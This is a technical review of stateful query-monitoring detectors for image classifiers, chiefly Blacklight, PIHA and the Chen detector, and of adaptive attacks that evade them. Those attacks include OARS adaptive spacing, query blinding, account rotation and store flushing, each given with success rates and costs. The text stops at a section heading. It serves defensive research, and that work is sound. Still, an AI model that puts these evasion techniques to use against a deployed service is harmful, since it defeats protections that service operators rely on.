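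Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that hash-based extractors are not continuous and estimate the ratio K_U/K_L by experiment. They added noise with a spread of 0.01 to 10,000 images and divided the change in features by the change in the image. On ImageNet these quotients varied more for PIHA than for Blacklight, which suggests that PIHA has a larger ratio. PIHA also had better detection rates. The paper treats this as support for the theorem, but the support is weak because a larger ratio only raises the upper bound on the detection rate and doesn't imply that a detector will reach it. The comparison also covers only two extractors, so something else about PIHA could explain the result.

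### False alarms grow with the store

In the general theorem, f is the chance that two particular natural images collide. Li and colleagues define the rate in the same way in their 2020 analysis. A working detector compares each query with everything in its store. If each comparison has an independent chance p of a collision, and the store holds N queries,

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

which is close to Np while that product is small.

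Suppose a store of a million images produces false alarms on 0.2% of queries, the rate Feng and colleagues found for Blacklight on about that many images. Then p is about two in a billion. With ten million stored images the rate would be 2%, and with a hundred million it would be 18%. The 2022 version of the Blacklight paper, also by Li and colleagues, cites 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation. If the store started each day empty, the false alarm rate would reach 45% by the end of the day and average about 25% over the day.

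To bring the rate back to 0.2% with 300 million stored images, the defender would have to make p about 300 times smaller. That would require a stricter threshold, which would detect fewer attack queries. The trade-off can therefore get worse as a service grows, even if the detector and the attacker stay the same. Wang and colleagues describe the length of the store as a balance between reliable detection and the cost of storage, but a longer store also produces more false alarms at the same threshold.

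Emptying the store more often keeps N down but also helps a patient attacker. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who stops at each rejection and resumes after the next reset. The fastest of the five attacks, HopSkipJump, needed 1,092 resets on average. It would take about three years if the service empties the store daily, but about 45 days if the service empties it hourly.

The same paper's tests on natural images show that the assumption of independent pairs is wrong. The researchers downloaded 80,000 photographs from Flickr for each of 20 search words and ran each set through Blacklight. The average false-positive rate was 0.37%, but it ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". Each set had the same number of queries, so the chance of a collision must depend on what the photographs show.

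Those rates also leave out the exact copies, an average of 1,036 per word, that the researchers removed beforehand. Blacklight would have flagged all of them, and counting them would raise the average rate to about 1.7%.

False-positive rates on video depart even further from the formula. Li and colleagues ran about 554,000 frames from the YouTube Faces collection through Blacklight and reported a false-positive rate of 1.74%. *Query Provenance Analysis* reports 31.68% on the same collection, with a store roughly thirty times smaller. A frame usually collides with another frame of the same video, so adding other people's videos to the store has little effect on the rate.

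Li and colleagues had again removed identical frames, 33,227 of them. Including them would raise their figure to about 7.3%, which still leaves most of the gap. The two groups may have extracted frames at different intervals or used different hash settings. Until someone explains the difference, the 29-point loss of clean accuracy calculated from the higher figure is best treated as the high end of a wide range of estimates.

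The false-positive rate should grow roughly in proportion to traffic for customers who send unrelated photographs, but for customers who send many similar pictures, it depends mostly on their own recent queries.

### The measured curves

The experiments are more informative about real thresholds than either theorem. Hooda and colleagues took a million images from ImageNet and a million from TinyImages, the collection of nearly 80 million small pictures from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They ran both sets through Blacklight and PIHA at many thresholds and recorded the false-positive rate at each. PIHA was too slow for the full ImageNet set, so they tested it on 100,000 images and extrapolated. That curve is the least certain of the four, because it depends on an assumption about how false alarms grow with the number of images.

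To measure detection, they added Gaussian noise at four levels to 100 images and recorded how often the detector matched each noisy image to its original. Each combination of detector, image set and noise level gives one curve of detection against false alarms.

In every case, a higher detection rate came with a higher false-positive rate. With more noise, the defender had to accept more false positives to detect the same share of queries. PIHA could reach higher detection rates than Blacklight on TinyImages, but both did badly on ImageNet once the noise spread exceeded 0.01.

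PIHA copes better with noise, probably because of how it computes its fingerprint. It blurs the image slightly, keeps only the hue, and adds up the values in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, so independent noise in the 49 values partly cancels. The fingerprint then records only how each block compares with its neighbours. Blacklight does no such averaging, and one value near the edge of a bin can change up to 20 hashes.

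These curves describe single noisy copies of an image, which are only part of an attack. They leave out the steps an attack takes between rounds of sampling and do not show whether the attack eventually succeeds. Each detection rate is based on 100 images, so small differences between curves mean little. The direction of the effect is still clear and agrees with the corrected toy model.

### What wider sampling costs the attacker

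More noise helps an attacker only up to a point, because noisier samples give a poorer direction of search. Over a very small neighbourhood, a model's confidence changes almost linearly, so a few samples show which way it slopes. Over a larger one, the slope itself changes. As a rough guide, the linear part of the response grows in proportion to the spread b and the curved part in proportion to b², so doubling b doubles the relative error from curvature.

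Hooda and colleagues estimated directions at several noise levels, followed each one, and recorded how much it increased the model's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Directions estimated with more noise increased the loss less. An attacker who widens the sampling to avoid detection therefore makes less progress with each step.

The paper also offers a theorem to explain the result, but its printed bound is false for small spreads. Let ∇ be the true gradient and G a table of k random noise vectors with spread b, one to a row. The theorem says that the length of G∇ lies within a fraction ε of the length of ∇ with probability at least

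1 − 2 exp(−k − (1 + ε)/(2b²)).

For k = 1 and b = 0.01, the formula gives a probability of practically 1. But with one noise vector, G∇ is a single random number whose typical size is a hundredth of the gradient's length. To come within half of the correct length, the noise would have to be at least 50 standard deviations from its mean, which never happens in practice. The formula is wrong here because the proof estimates the chance that the result is too large and doubles it to cover both kinds of error, but with little noise the result is almost always too small. An attacker could correct the length by dividing by b anyway. The direction matters, and the theorem does not cover it, so the argument that the attacker is worse off rests on the measured loss.

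Other experiments support this. Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every query of five attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 20 runs at each setting. The table gives the share of runs that found an adversarial example when nothing rejected their queries. The ECO attack searches a limited set of possible changes instead of estimating a gradient.

| Attack | Noise 0.0001 | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 |
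|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using confidence scores | 85% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| NES, using labels only | 25% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 90% | 90% | 45% | 0% |
| ECO | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 95% | 10% | 5% | 0% |

The table overstates how much added noise hinders a careful attacker. Each attack here adds noise on top of its own sampling, then treats the answer as if it were for the image without the noise. An attacker can instead sample more widely and account for that when estimating the direction. Chen and colleagues did this with NES and found it reasonably successful up to a sampling radius of 0.064. Their query limit was fifty times that of the other experiment, so part of the effect of wide sampling may be that the attack needs more queries, not that it fails.

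More queries give the detector more chances to catch the attack. Whether the attacker gains overall depends on the feature extractor. Chen and colleagues tested a version of NES that disguises each query by changing its brightness. When they raised the average size of the change from 2.32 to 5.10 in pixel distance and widened the gradient sampling tenfold, the attack's success rate fell from 55% to 43%, and the average number of queries in a successful attack rose from 13,500 to 24,500.

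With the wider changes, a detector based on plain pixel distance, with a threshold of 5.07, raised 60 alarms per successful attack instead of 263. The paper's own detector, which uses the neural encoder, raised 481 instead of 264. Both before and after the change, the neural detector raised one alarm every 51 queries, which is as often as it can, given its minimum of 50 stored queries. The attacker therefore needed about 200 fewer accounts against the pixel-distance detector and about 200 more against the neural one.

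Larger changes sometimes made the attack more likely to succeed. As the changes grew, the success rate rose from 23% to 37% when the attack altered contrast instead of brightness, and from 27% to 42% when it rescaled pixel values. The attack also used more queries in both cases.

### A curve for each way of attacking

A simple calculation shows how an attacker might weigh these effects against a service that rejects flagged queries. Suppose that an attack with noise b needs m(b) answers to succeed, and that the detector flags a share D(b) of its queries at the current threshold. If rejections cost the attacker nothing but the query, the attack needs about

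m(b) / (1 − D(b))

queries in total. Take the corrected bounds from the toy model as the detection rates. At b = 0.10, the attacker gets one answer for roughly every 570 queries. At b = 0.15, nearly every query gets an answer. Even if the wider noise tripled the number of answers needed, the attack would take about 175 times fewer queries. Past that point, more noise would bring hardly any more answers and would only worsen the direction, so the best spread for the attacker is a moderate one.

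The defender needs more than one curve to see that spread. Setting the threshold determines the false-positive rate, because customers don't change their photographs in response to the detector, but the detection rate also depends on b and on everything else attackers can vary, such as step length or how they disguise queries. Each of these behaviours has its own curve, and the attacker chooses among them after the defender has set the threshold. A curve measured with an attack's published settings shows the protection only against attackers who keep those settings.

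## The same detectors tested with fixed and with adjusted attacks

The Chen detector and Blacklight both did well in their original tests, first against fixed attacks and then against attacks their designers had adapted. In 2023, Feng and colleagues ran self-adjusting attacks against Blacklight and several similar detectors. Most of the protection disappeared, but customers still faced the same false-positive rates.

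### The Chen detector and the cost in accounts

Chen and colleagues ran targeted versions of NES and the Boundary Attack against their detector on CIFAR-10, so each attack had to make the classifier return a particular, randomly chosen wrong label. Every attack succeeded, but the detector raised an average of 288 alarms per adversarial example against the Boundary Attack and 6,377 against NES. If the service closes an account at each alarm, the attacker needs about that many accounts per example.

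The length of the attacks explains both counts almost completely. The detector needs at least 50 stored queries before it can raise an alarm, so it can raise at most one every 51 queries. Dividing the attacks' average lengths of 14,720 and 325,200 queries by 51 gives 289 and 6,376. The detector therefore flagged these attacks about as often as it could. A larger threshold would have led to hardly any more alarms, and a somewhat smaller one might have led to just as many while flagging fewer customers.

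The same paper introduced query blinding to imitate an attacker who knows about the detector. The attacker disguises each image before sending it, changing the pixels a lot in a way that should preserve the label, and treats the answer as if it were for the undisguised image. The researchers tried eight simple disguises, including rotation, cropping and changes of brightness. They also reduced the number of samples used to estimate each confidence score from 50 to 2, which makes an attack shorter but less reliable. When the disguise was to rescale the pixel values, using fewer samples lowered the success rate from 83% to 27% and the number of alarms per successful attack from 6,614 to 246.

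A ninth disguise was a neural network that the researchers trained to change an image as much as possible without changing its label. They trained it against a stand-in classifier, built from a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, so that the network had no access to the model under attack. The last column of the table gives the number of queries per alarm.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries per success | Alarms per success | Queries per alarm |
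|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES, rotation | 7% | 10,200 | 198 | 52 |
| NES, trained network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary Attack, brightness | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack, trained network | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
| Substitute model trained on distant queries | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The simple disguises reduced the number of alarms only because the attacks were shorter. The trained network made queries harder to flag and set off 97 alarms, the fewest of any attack that succeeded more than half the time. The same attack set off only 12 alarms against a version of the detector that used plain pixel distance, so the neural encoder did help the detector catch it.

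These averages leave out failed runs, which also use up accounts. If a failed run uses up as many as a successful one, an attacker needs about 128 accounts per adversarial example with the trained network and nearly 600 with the substitute model.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid 97 alarms, assuming the attacker somehow knew when each one was due. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, waiting for the store to clear each time would take over a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can push out the old ones with unrelated images. At $1.50 per thousand queries, that would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 with no detector.

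All of this assumes that the service returns only labels. In an appendix, the paper reports that NES defeats the detector when the service also returns confidence scores, because an attacker can estimate the scores for one image from those of images further away.

### Blacklight's original results

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with eight fixed attacks on four classifiers, which recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet images. They attacked 1,000 images for each combination of attack and classifier, or 500 for ImageNet, and allowed 100,000 queries per image. No attack succeeded on any classifier when Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged. The Boundary Attack, which was the hardest to detect, never succeeded even with a million queries.

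On CIFAR-10, the eight attacks succeeded between 89% and 100% of the time without Blacklight, so the drop to zero is impressive. Some of the zeros on other datasets mean little because the attack rarely worked in the first place. For example, the label-only version of NES fooled the undefended digit classifier on only 1% of images.

Blacklight flagged at least 96.8% of the queries in seven of the eight attacks on CIFAR-10, and 64.4% in the Boundary Attack, which takes longer to approach the image under attack. The false-positive rate was below 0.1% on all four test sets and 0.37% on a million random ImageNet images. On these figures, a service could stop all eight attacks and lose less than half a percentage point of clean accuracy.

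The designers then adapted the attacks by adding noise to the queries, shifting, rotating and enlarging the images, and increasing the step size of NES more than a thousandfold. Blacklight flagged every adapted attack that would have succeeded without it. But an attack counted as flagged if Blacklight detected it even once before it finished, so the attacks might still have succeeded against a service that only rejects queries.

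Their most elaborate attack used rejections to work out how coarsely Blacklight rounds pixel values and how long its hashing window is, then altered each query to change as many hashes as possible. It succeeded in 15% to 25% of runs on CIFAR-10, depending on the underlying attack. After the designers added a secret random offset to the pixel values before rounding, it never succeeded. They also told an attacker the window length and rounding step, and that attacker never succeeded either. Its queries escaped detection, but the alterations were so large that the answers no longer helped the search.

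This attacker changed its queries more than Blacklight required. Each altered query had to differ from every earlier one in all of its hashes, although Blacklight lets a query through if it shares up to 25 of its 50 hashes with an earlier one. Li and colleagues had compared the two policies in the 2020 version of the paper. Alterations that avoided every match exceeded the perturbation budget after 23 queries, while alterations just large enough to pass stayed within it for 533. The budget was an odd limit to use here, since the paper defines it as applying only to the finished adversarial example and not to the queries used to find it.

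Li and colleagues concluded from the later tests that attackers' two goals, escaping detection and making progress, conflict. The conflict is real, and wide sampling does degrade the attacker's estimates. But a person chose the size of every alteration in advance, so the experiments did not establish whether some intermediate spacing would satisfy both goals.

### Rejections as feedback

Feng and colleagues' method, oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), uses the detector's responses to choose the spacing. An oracle here is anything that answers an attacker's queries. The attack measures how often the service rejects queries at different spacings, so it can find roughly the smallest spacing at which rejections are rare. Answers are most useful near that spacing. When the service still rejects a query, the attack replaces it with a new random one.

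OARS is an add-on for existing attacks, and the researchers applied it to six of them. An attacker using it doesn't need to know which detector the service uses. Three of the six, NES, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, were described earlier. Of the others, QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump that samples in fewer dimensions, Square changes random square patches of the image, and SurFree tries one direction after another without estimating a gradient. Blacklight ran throughout, and the query counts include the queries used to find the right spacing.

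Each success rate in the table comes from 100 images, and the number in brackets is the average number of queries in a successful attack. When the attacks ran with their published settings and stopped at the first rejection, all twelve success rates were 0%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, replaces rejected queries | CIFAR-10, full OARS | ImageNet, replaces rejected queries | ImageNet, full OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
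| NES | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 0% | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | 0% | 93% (218) | 0% | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 0% | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 0% | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | 79% (48) | 81% (145) | 71% (204) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary Attack | 7% (682) | 98% (3,302) | 28% (1,024) | 38% (4,262) |

Adjusting the six attacks raised their success rates on CIFAR-10 from 0% to between 81% and 99%, and a repeat on 1,000 images gave 83% to 99%. On ImageNet, the adjusted attacks succeeded 38% to 100% of the time, but an attacker can choose the one that works best. On a dataset of celebrity faces, success rates were 73% to 100%.

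Query blinding with random rotation, shifting and zooming did much worse than OARS in the same experiments. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, four of the six attacks never succeeded, and SurFree succeeded once in 100 tries. Square succeeded 33% of the time, with an average of two queries, so Blacklight had almost nothing to compare in those attacks.

PIHA has a more noise-tolerant fingerprint than Blacklight but did no better overall. OARS success rates against it ranged from 67% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and from 46% to 100% on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues later confirmed the main result independently by running OARS versions of the same six attacks against both detectors, with success rates between 37% and 100%. They also found Blacklight more vulnerable on the small CIFAR-10 images. Researchers who propose new detectors now commonly test them against OARS, as Lee and colleagues and *Query Provenance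 Analysis* do.

Getting past the detector takes some extra queries. NES needs about 900 on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and 1,540 with Blacklight in place. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest increase, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, adds about $18.

Like the Chen detector's alarm counts, these costs are averages over successful attacks. HopSkipJump failed on half of the ImageNet images. If each failure used its full allowance of 100,000 queries, the attack used nearly 128,000 queries per adversarial example, at a cost of between $130 and $190. For NES on CIFAR-10, the same correction adds only about 1,000 queries. Blacklight therefore imposes a real expense on some attackers, but an attacker who can choose the method can mostly avoid it.

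### What an attack does after a rejection

Part of the gap between 0% and these success rates comes from the rule for ending an attack. Feng and colleagues ended their baseline runs at the first collision. Replacing the rejected query and continuing raised SurFree's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 79%, even without adjusting the spacing. Adjusting the spacing as well added only two percentage points and tripled the number of queries.

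An attack that gives up after one rejection is a reasonable model of an attacker if the service closes the attacker's only account, but a poor one if the service rejects the query and leaves the account open, as Blacklight's designers recommend.

The two groups disagree about what the original tests did. Feng and colleagues write that attacks in earlier work stopped at the first collision. Li and colleagues write that their attackers kept submitting queries after rejections, up to the limit of 100,000, and still never succeeded. Both could be accurate about their own experiments if they meant different things by "continuing". An attack program that needs an answer to every query may make no progress when answers are missing, however many more queries it sends. Someone has to modify the program to draw a new query in place of the rejected one, which is a small change.

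The attackers' goals also differed. Li and colleagues required a particular wrong label from every attack, whereas Feng and colleagues accepted any wrong label from SurFree, Square and the Boundary Attack. The first goal is much harder: SurFree averaged 1,396 queries in the first set of experiments, with no detector present, and 48 in the second. The rise from 0% to 79% is a valid comparison within the later paper, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between the two papers to the stopping rule.

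### Adjusting the spacing

For most attacks, nearly all of the gain comes from adjusting the spacing between samples. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA stayed at 0% success against Blacklight on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when they only replaced rejected queries. These three attacks estimate a gradient from many samples around one point. If the samples are too close together, the service also rejects any new random sample drawn at the same distance. With adjusted spacing, the attacks reached 82% to 99% success on CIFAR-10. All three were targeted, so their success can't be explained by the easier goal of an untargeted attack.

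More adjustment did not always help. Against PIHA on CIFAR-10, SurFree succeeded on 74% of images when it only replaced rejected queries and on 67% with the full method, which also spaces queries more widely. Wider spacing makes each answer less useful, and SurFree apparently passed PIHA often enough without it. A tester who ran only the full method would have slightly underestimated the danger from SurFree.

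An attacker can also avoid collisions from the start. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that randomises its queries so that their fingerprints do not match. According to the paper, this lets the attack evade Blacklight. Its tests also use the strict stopping rule, under which a run fails as soon as Blacklight flags it.

### Attacks that need fewer queries

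Query-based attacks also needed far fewer queries after 2019, which matters most for a detector that counts accounts. Feng and colleagues ran the six attacks with their ordinary settings against the Chen detector and opened a new account after each ban. The counts in the table include one extra account, used to find out whether the service bans accounts and keeps a separate store for each.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Accounts |
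|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 98% | 67 | 2 |
| SurFree | 100% | 146 | 3 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 680 | 14 |
| NES | 100% | 861 | 18 |
| QEBA | 100% | 948 | 19 |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 1,063 | 21 |

Once again the number of accounts is close to the number of queries divided by 51. The detector worked as well in 2023 as in 2019, but it has only two chances to raise an alarm during an attack of 146 queries. By the 2019 calculation, waiting out three alarms on a service that keeps queries for 100 hours takes less than two weeks instead of over a year. Flushing a store of 10,000 queries three times costs about $45 instead of $1,500.

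Some of this improvement comes from easier conditions. The NES attack in the table uses confidence scores, while the 2019 version used only labels. Square, SurFree and the Boundary Attack only had to produce any wrong label, and four of the attacks had a looser limit on how much they could change the image.

Tests by Li and colleagues on undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, in which every attack had to produce a particular label, give a fairer measure of progress. The Boundary Attack took 6,082 queries on average, while three newer attacks under the same limit on changes to the image, HopSkipJump, QEBA and SurFree, averaged between 1,009 and 1,396. At one alarm per 51 queries, the Boundary Attack would need about 119 accounts and the newer attacks between 20 and 27, a reduction by a factor of four to six. The figures of two or three accounts also depend on the attacker accepting any wrong label.

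Li and colleagues also tested the Chen detector with attackers who moved to a new account after each ban. All eight attacks succeeded as often as they did with no detector, and the detector flagged between 1.0% and 2.1% of their queries. They took this as evidence that account bans cannot protect a service. That follows if accounts are practically free, but if each one requires a verified identity, even 20 could be a serious obstacle.

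### Raising the threshold

If attackers respond to a detector by making their queries less similar, the obvious countermeasure is to flag less similar queries. Feng and colleagues tried this with Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and measured the effect on customers and attackers. They express the threshold as the share of hashes that may differ between two matching fingerprints. The default threshold, 0.5, flags a query that shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with a stored one. A threshold of 0.7 flags a query that shares more than 15.

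The change raised the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and all six OARS attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The attacks didn't have to be redesigned for the new setting, since the distances between their queries grew with the threshold when it was set to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

The next table converts these results into clean and robust accuracy, using the classifier's accuracy of 91.73% and assuming that it labelled every attacked image correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy assumes that the service rejects flagged queries. Robust accuracy leaves out false alarms, so it can be slightly higher than clean accuracy.

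| Threshold | False-positive rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, fixed attacks | Robust accuracy, OARS attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 91.55% | 91.73% | 0.9% to 17.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.9% | 90.90% | 91.73% | Below 33.9% |

The higher threshold lowers clean accuracy by 0.65 points. With fixed attacks, it appears to bring no benefit, because every attack was already failing. With OARS attacks, it may improve robust accuracy. SurFree was the least successful of the six at the default threshold, leaving robust accuracy at 17.4%. The higher threshold could have raised that by as much as 16.5 points, which would be worth the 0.65-point loss in clean accuracy.

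Whether it did so is unclear, because the paper gives only a lower limit of 63% for the success rates of the attacks at 0.7. The success rate of the best attack matters most to a service, and it could be anywhere from just over 63% to 100%. Either way, robust accuracy below 34% is far lower than the 91.73% that the fixed attacks suggested.

Feng and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy falls before the attacker has to space queries so widely that the attack stops working. Their data support this only up to a threshold of 0.7. A false-positive rate of 0.9% is still small compared with the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, and a service with varied traffic might accept more false positives. The limit would come sooner on video frames, where Blacklight can flag far more benign queries even at the default threshold.

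Li and colleagues, who designed Blacklight, had made the same change to its threshold in one of their own experiments, and false positives rose by a similar amount, 0.74 percentage points. When they gave attackers a larger perturbation budget, Blacklight missed some attacks entirely. At three times the usual budget, it flagged 75% of Boundary attacks and 55% of HopSkipJump attacks at least once. Lowering the required number of shared hashes from 25 to 15 raised these figures to 100% and 80%. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so a single run changes it by five percentage points. They present the lower threshold as a way to compensate for unusually generous budgets, but the results also form a small trade-off curve, which became visible only once some attacks were getting past the detector.

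### How a fixed attack flattens the curve

A fixed attack keeps its queries at the spacing its designer chose, usually long before the detector existed. For NES and similar attacks, that spacing is so small that consecutive queries share nearly all of their hashes, while two ordinary images share almost none. Any threshold between those two levels of overlap stops the attack. A tester who tries several such thresholds will measure a 0% attack success rate at each, and only the false-positive rate will change.

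Against fixed attacks, the sensible choice is the threshold with the fewest false alarms. Li and colleagues (2020) write that the threshold controls the trade-off between detection and false positives. They chose 25 shared hashes because it kept false positives below 0.1% and detection high for nearly all their attacks. Chen and colleagues set their threshold directly from a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Neither choice reduced the measured protection against fixed attacks.

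Choosing a threshold this way also helps the adaptive attacker. Allowing fewer false alarms means reducing the distance at which queries collide, and a self-adjusting attack has to keep its queries farther apart than that distance. When the attack adjusts, moving the threshold changes how useful the model's answers are to the attacker, and so how many attacks succeed. As false alarms fall, successful attacks rise, so the tester has to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for more protection.

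Fixed attacks can also hide differences between detectors. If two detectors both hold fixed attacks to 0% success, the one with fewer false alarms looks better. But it may have fewer false alarms because it matches only images that are almost identical, which may make it easier to evade than the other.

### Repairs that did not restore protection

Feng and colleagues also tested Blacklight with four new combinations of window length and rounding step, each with the threshold set to keep the false-positive rate at 0.2%. Under every combination, all six attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time, and at least one reached 99%. The results vary somewhat between runs. For QEBA at the default settings, the paper reports a success rate of 98% in one table and 86% in another.

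They also replaced Blacklight's fingerprint with PHash and Facebook's PDQ, two established methods for recognising altered copies of a picture. Although these are much less sensitive to small changes, NES with OARS still succeeded on 99% and 96% of images. Li and colleagues had rejected this kind of fingerprint because one they tried, dhash, flagged over 10% of their Flickr photographs and 67% of their video frames.

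Requiring each query to pass both Blacklight and PIHA gave a little more protection. OARS success rates on CIFAR-10 were between 63% and 95%, one to nine percentage points lower for each attack than against PIHA alone. But customers' queries also have to pass both detectors, so the combined false-positive rate is at least as high as that of the worse detector. The attack needed no modification, since it responds to rejections the same way whichever detector caused them.

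The Chen detector would have more chances to catch a short attack if it required fewer than 50 stored queries before raising an alarm. But with fewer neighbours, its distance threshold would have to be much smaller to keep false alarms at 0.1%, so an attacker could more easily space queries farther apart than the threshold.

Text classifiers seem to have the same weakness. Li and colleagues adapted Blacklight to film reviews and stopped three attacks that replace words, with a false-positive rate of 0.49%. Feng and colleagues confirmed the result for one of these attacks, TextFooler, whose success rate fell from 100% to 0%. A version that adjusted how much it edited each query then succeeded on 78% of reviews, but it had to change 20% of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

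OARS needs someone to choose the range of spacings it searches. Feng and colleagues did this separately for each set of images by watching the attack on one or two examples, which took about 1,000 queries. They tested only a handful of detectors and say that more must be tested before anyone can predict how many extra queries an attacker will need against a given design. They also did not test OARS on a service that hides its rejections by returning random labels.

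## Attacker and detector trained against each other

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran OARS against a service that hides its alarms behind false labels. They also built their own self-adjusting attack and let the detector learn from attacks. They claim that only a properly adaptive attacker can measure the trade-off reliably, and they support this with a theoretical argument and a series of experiments. The argument has gaps, but the experiments are more convincing. In one of them, nearly all of a detector's protection disappeared while clean accuracy stayed the same.

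### Why a detector would need memory

The HopSkipJump attack repeatedly moves to the border between two labels, estimates the gradient there from the labels of nearby samples, and takes a step in that direction. According to Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, these steps bring the attack within ε of the original image if the service always returns the model's most probable label. To keep the attack farther away, the service must sometimes return something else, and its response to the same image must be able to change depending on earlier queries.

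The claim about ε relies on a convergence theorem in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), the paper that introduced the attack. Let r be the cosine of the angle between two directions: the line from the original image to the attack's current point, and the gradient at that point. After t steps,

0 ≤ 1 − r ≤ c × t^(q − 1),

where c is a constant and q, between ½ and 1, sets how fast the steps shrink. As t grows, r approaches 1, so the line meets the border at a right angle. Points where this happens include the nearest point of the border, but the theorem doesn't limit how far away they are. If the border is at least 10 units away everywhere, the attack ends at least 10 units away, whatever ε is.

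The theorem also assumes exact gradients, a smooth model and only two labels. For gradients estimated from labels, the same paper proves that the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇‖²),

where δ is the sampling radius, d the number of pixel values, L a limit on how quickly the gradient changes and ‖∇‖ its length. The error term grows with the square of the radius, so the guarantee becomes useless to an attacker who samples widely to avoid a detector.

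The experiments include a counterexample on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An adversarially trained classifier with no detector and no memory kept HopSkipJump at an average distance of 3.41 after 5,000 queries. An attack counted as successful at a distance of 3 or less, and HopSkipJump succeeded on only 30% of images. More queries might have brought it closer, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed.

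The part of the argument about memory is correct, since a model without memory must give identical images the same label, whoever sends them. But memory can distinguish them only if the queries that came before differ. This detector ignores accounts, so a customer and an attacker who send the same image at the same point in the stream get the same answer. Customers will rarely send an attacker's noisy, blended images anyway. Tramèr's proof that robust detection without memory is about as hard as robust classification is a better reason to use memory.

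### Fixed policies and best responses

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that a detector becomes exploitable as soon as its policy, the rules it uses to choose what to do, stops changing. An attacker can then treat the detector as a fixed part of the environment and learn the best way past it, so the detector has to adapt too.

The work they cite for this makes a narrower claim. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, consider two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value, v*, which is the result a player can guarantee against the strongest opponent. If b(π) is the opponent's best response to a policy π, then the policy falls short by

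v* − v(π, b(π)),

where v is the player's expected result. The shortfall is positive for a suboptimal policy and zero for an optimal one, even if the optimal policy never changes.

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explains that every game in a broad class has at least one optimal policy that stays fixed over time, though that policy may have to involve chance. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who picks at random, choosing each option a third of the time, gains nothing by adapting, and an opponent gains nothing from knowing the rule.

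A fixed detector with some secret randomness could therefore, in principle, do as well as one that keeps learning. But each side sees only part of the game, so a good fixed rule may have to use a long history. Even the optimal detector might let many attacks through if the value of the game is poor for the defender. And since nobody knows how to compute an optimal detector, any real one probably has weaknesses that a learning attacker can find. Testing against such an attacker is therefore still good practical advice, even though the proof does not hold.

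The paper's formal account of learning also leaves out each side's actual goals. It rewards the attacker for every query that the detector doesn't flag, so an attacker could earn the full reward by sending unrelated images. Under misdirection, the attacker also would not see which queries the detector had flagged. The detector is rewarded for each attack query it flags, so it could maximise its reward by flagging every query from everyone, which would severely disrupt the service for customers.

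The experiments use more sensible rewards. Attackers earn rewards mainly for getting closer to the original image, a distance they can measure themselves. The detector loses one point when a benign query gets a wrong answer and earns up to one point when it gets a correct answer. This reward shrinks the more widely the detector was looking for attacks. The numbers the designer chooses help determine how often the trained detector raises false alarms.

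### The experimental game

The detector uses a neural encoder like the Chen detector's, but it compares a new query only with the most recent query it flagged. If the two are within a certain radius of each other, it flags the new query, which becomes the reference for the next one. The researchers chose the radius by hand in the fixed version, while a reinforcement-learning program resets it for every query in the learning version.

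In the paper's proof and one of its diagrams, the service's answer to a flagged query indicates to the attacker that the query failed. The experiments use misdirection with the second most probable label, which doesn't always indicate failure. When a query falls just on the original image's side of the decision boundary, that label may be the one the attacker wants. A real service could avoid returning it only if it knew the attacker's target.

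The two attacks, both targeted, are HopSkipJump and BAGS. BAGS is a variant of the Boundary Attack that favours smooth changes and concentrates on the parts of the picture where the starting image differs from the original. The self-adjusting versions use reinforcement learning to control three settings of HopSkipJump, including its sampling radius, and four of BAGS.

Each attack starts from an image that already has the target label. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance between this image and the original is 20. The limit is a distance of 3, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 0.054, which is close to the budget of 0.05 per value in earlier experiments. The attacker has 5,000 queries per image, compared with 100,000 in the tests by Feng and colleagues.

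After each answer, a simulated coin toss decides whether the next query comes from the attacker or a benign user, so about half of all queries are benign. The researchers added noise to the benign images so that the detector could not recognise attacks by their noise alone. Every result comes from the same 100 test images, which the model classified correctly before the attack.

The limit of 5,000 queries applies only to the test. Before the test, the attacking programs trained against the same detector for 20,000 to 400,000 steps. A real attacker would need to send the training queries to the service or train on a good copy of it, but could then reuse the trained attack on any number of images.

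### The same detector with two kinds of attacker

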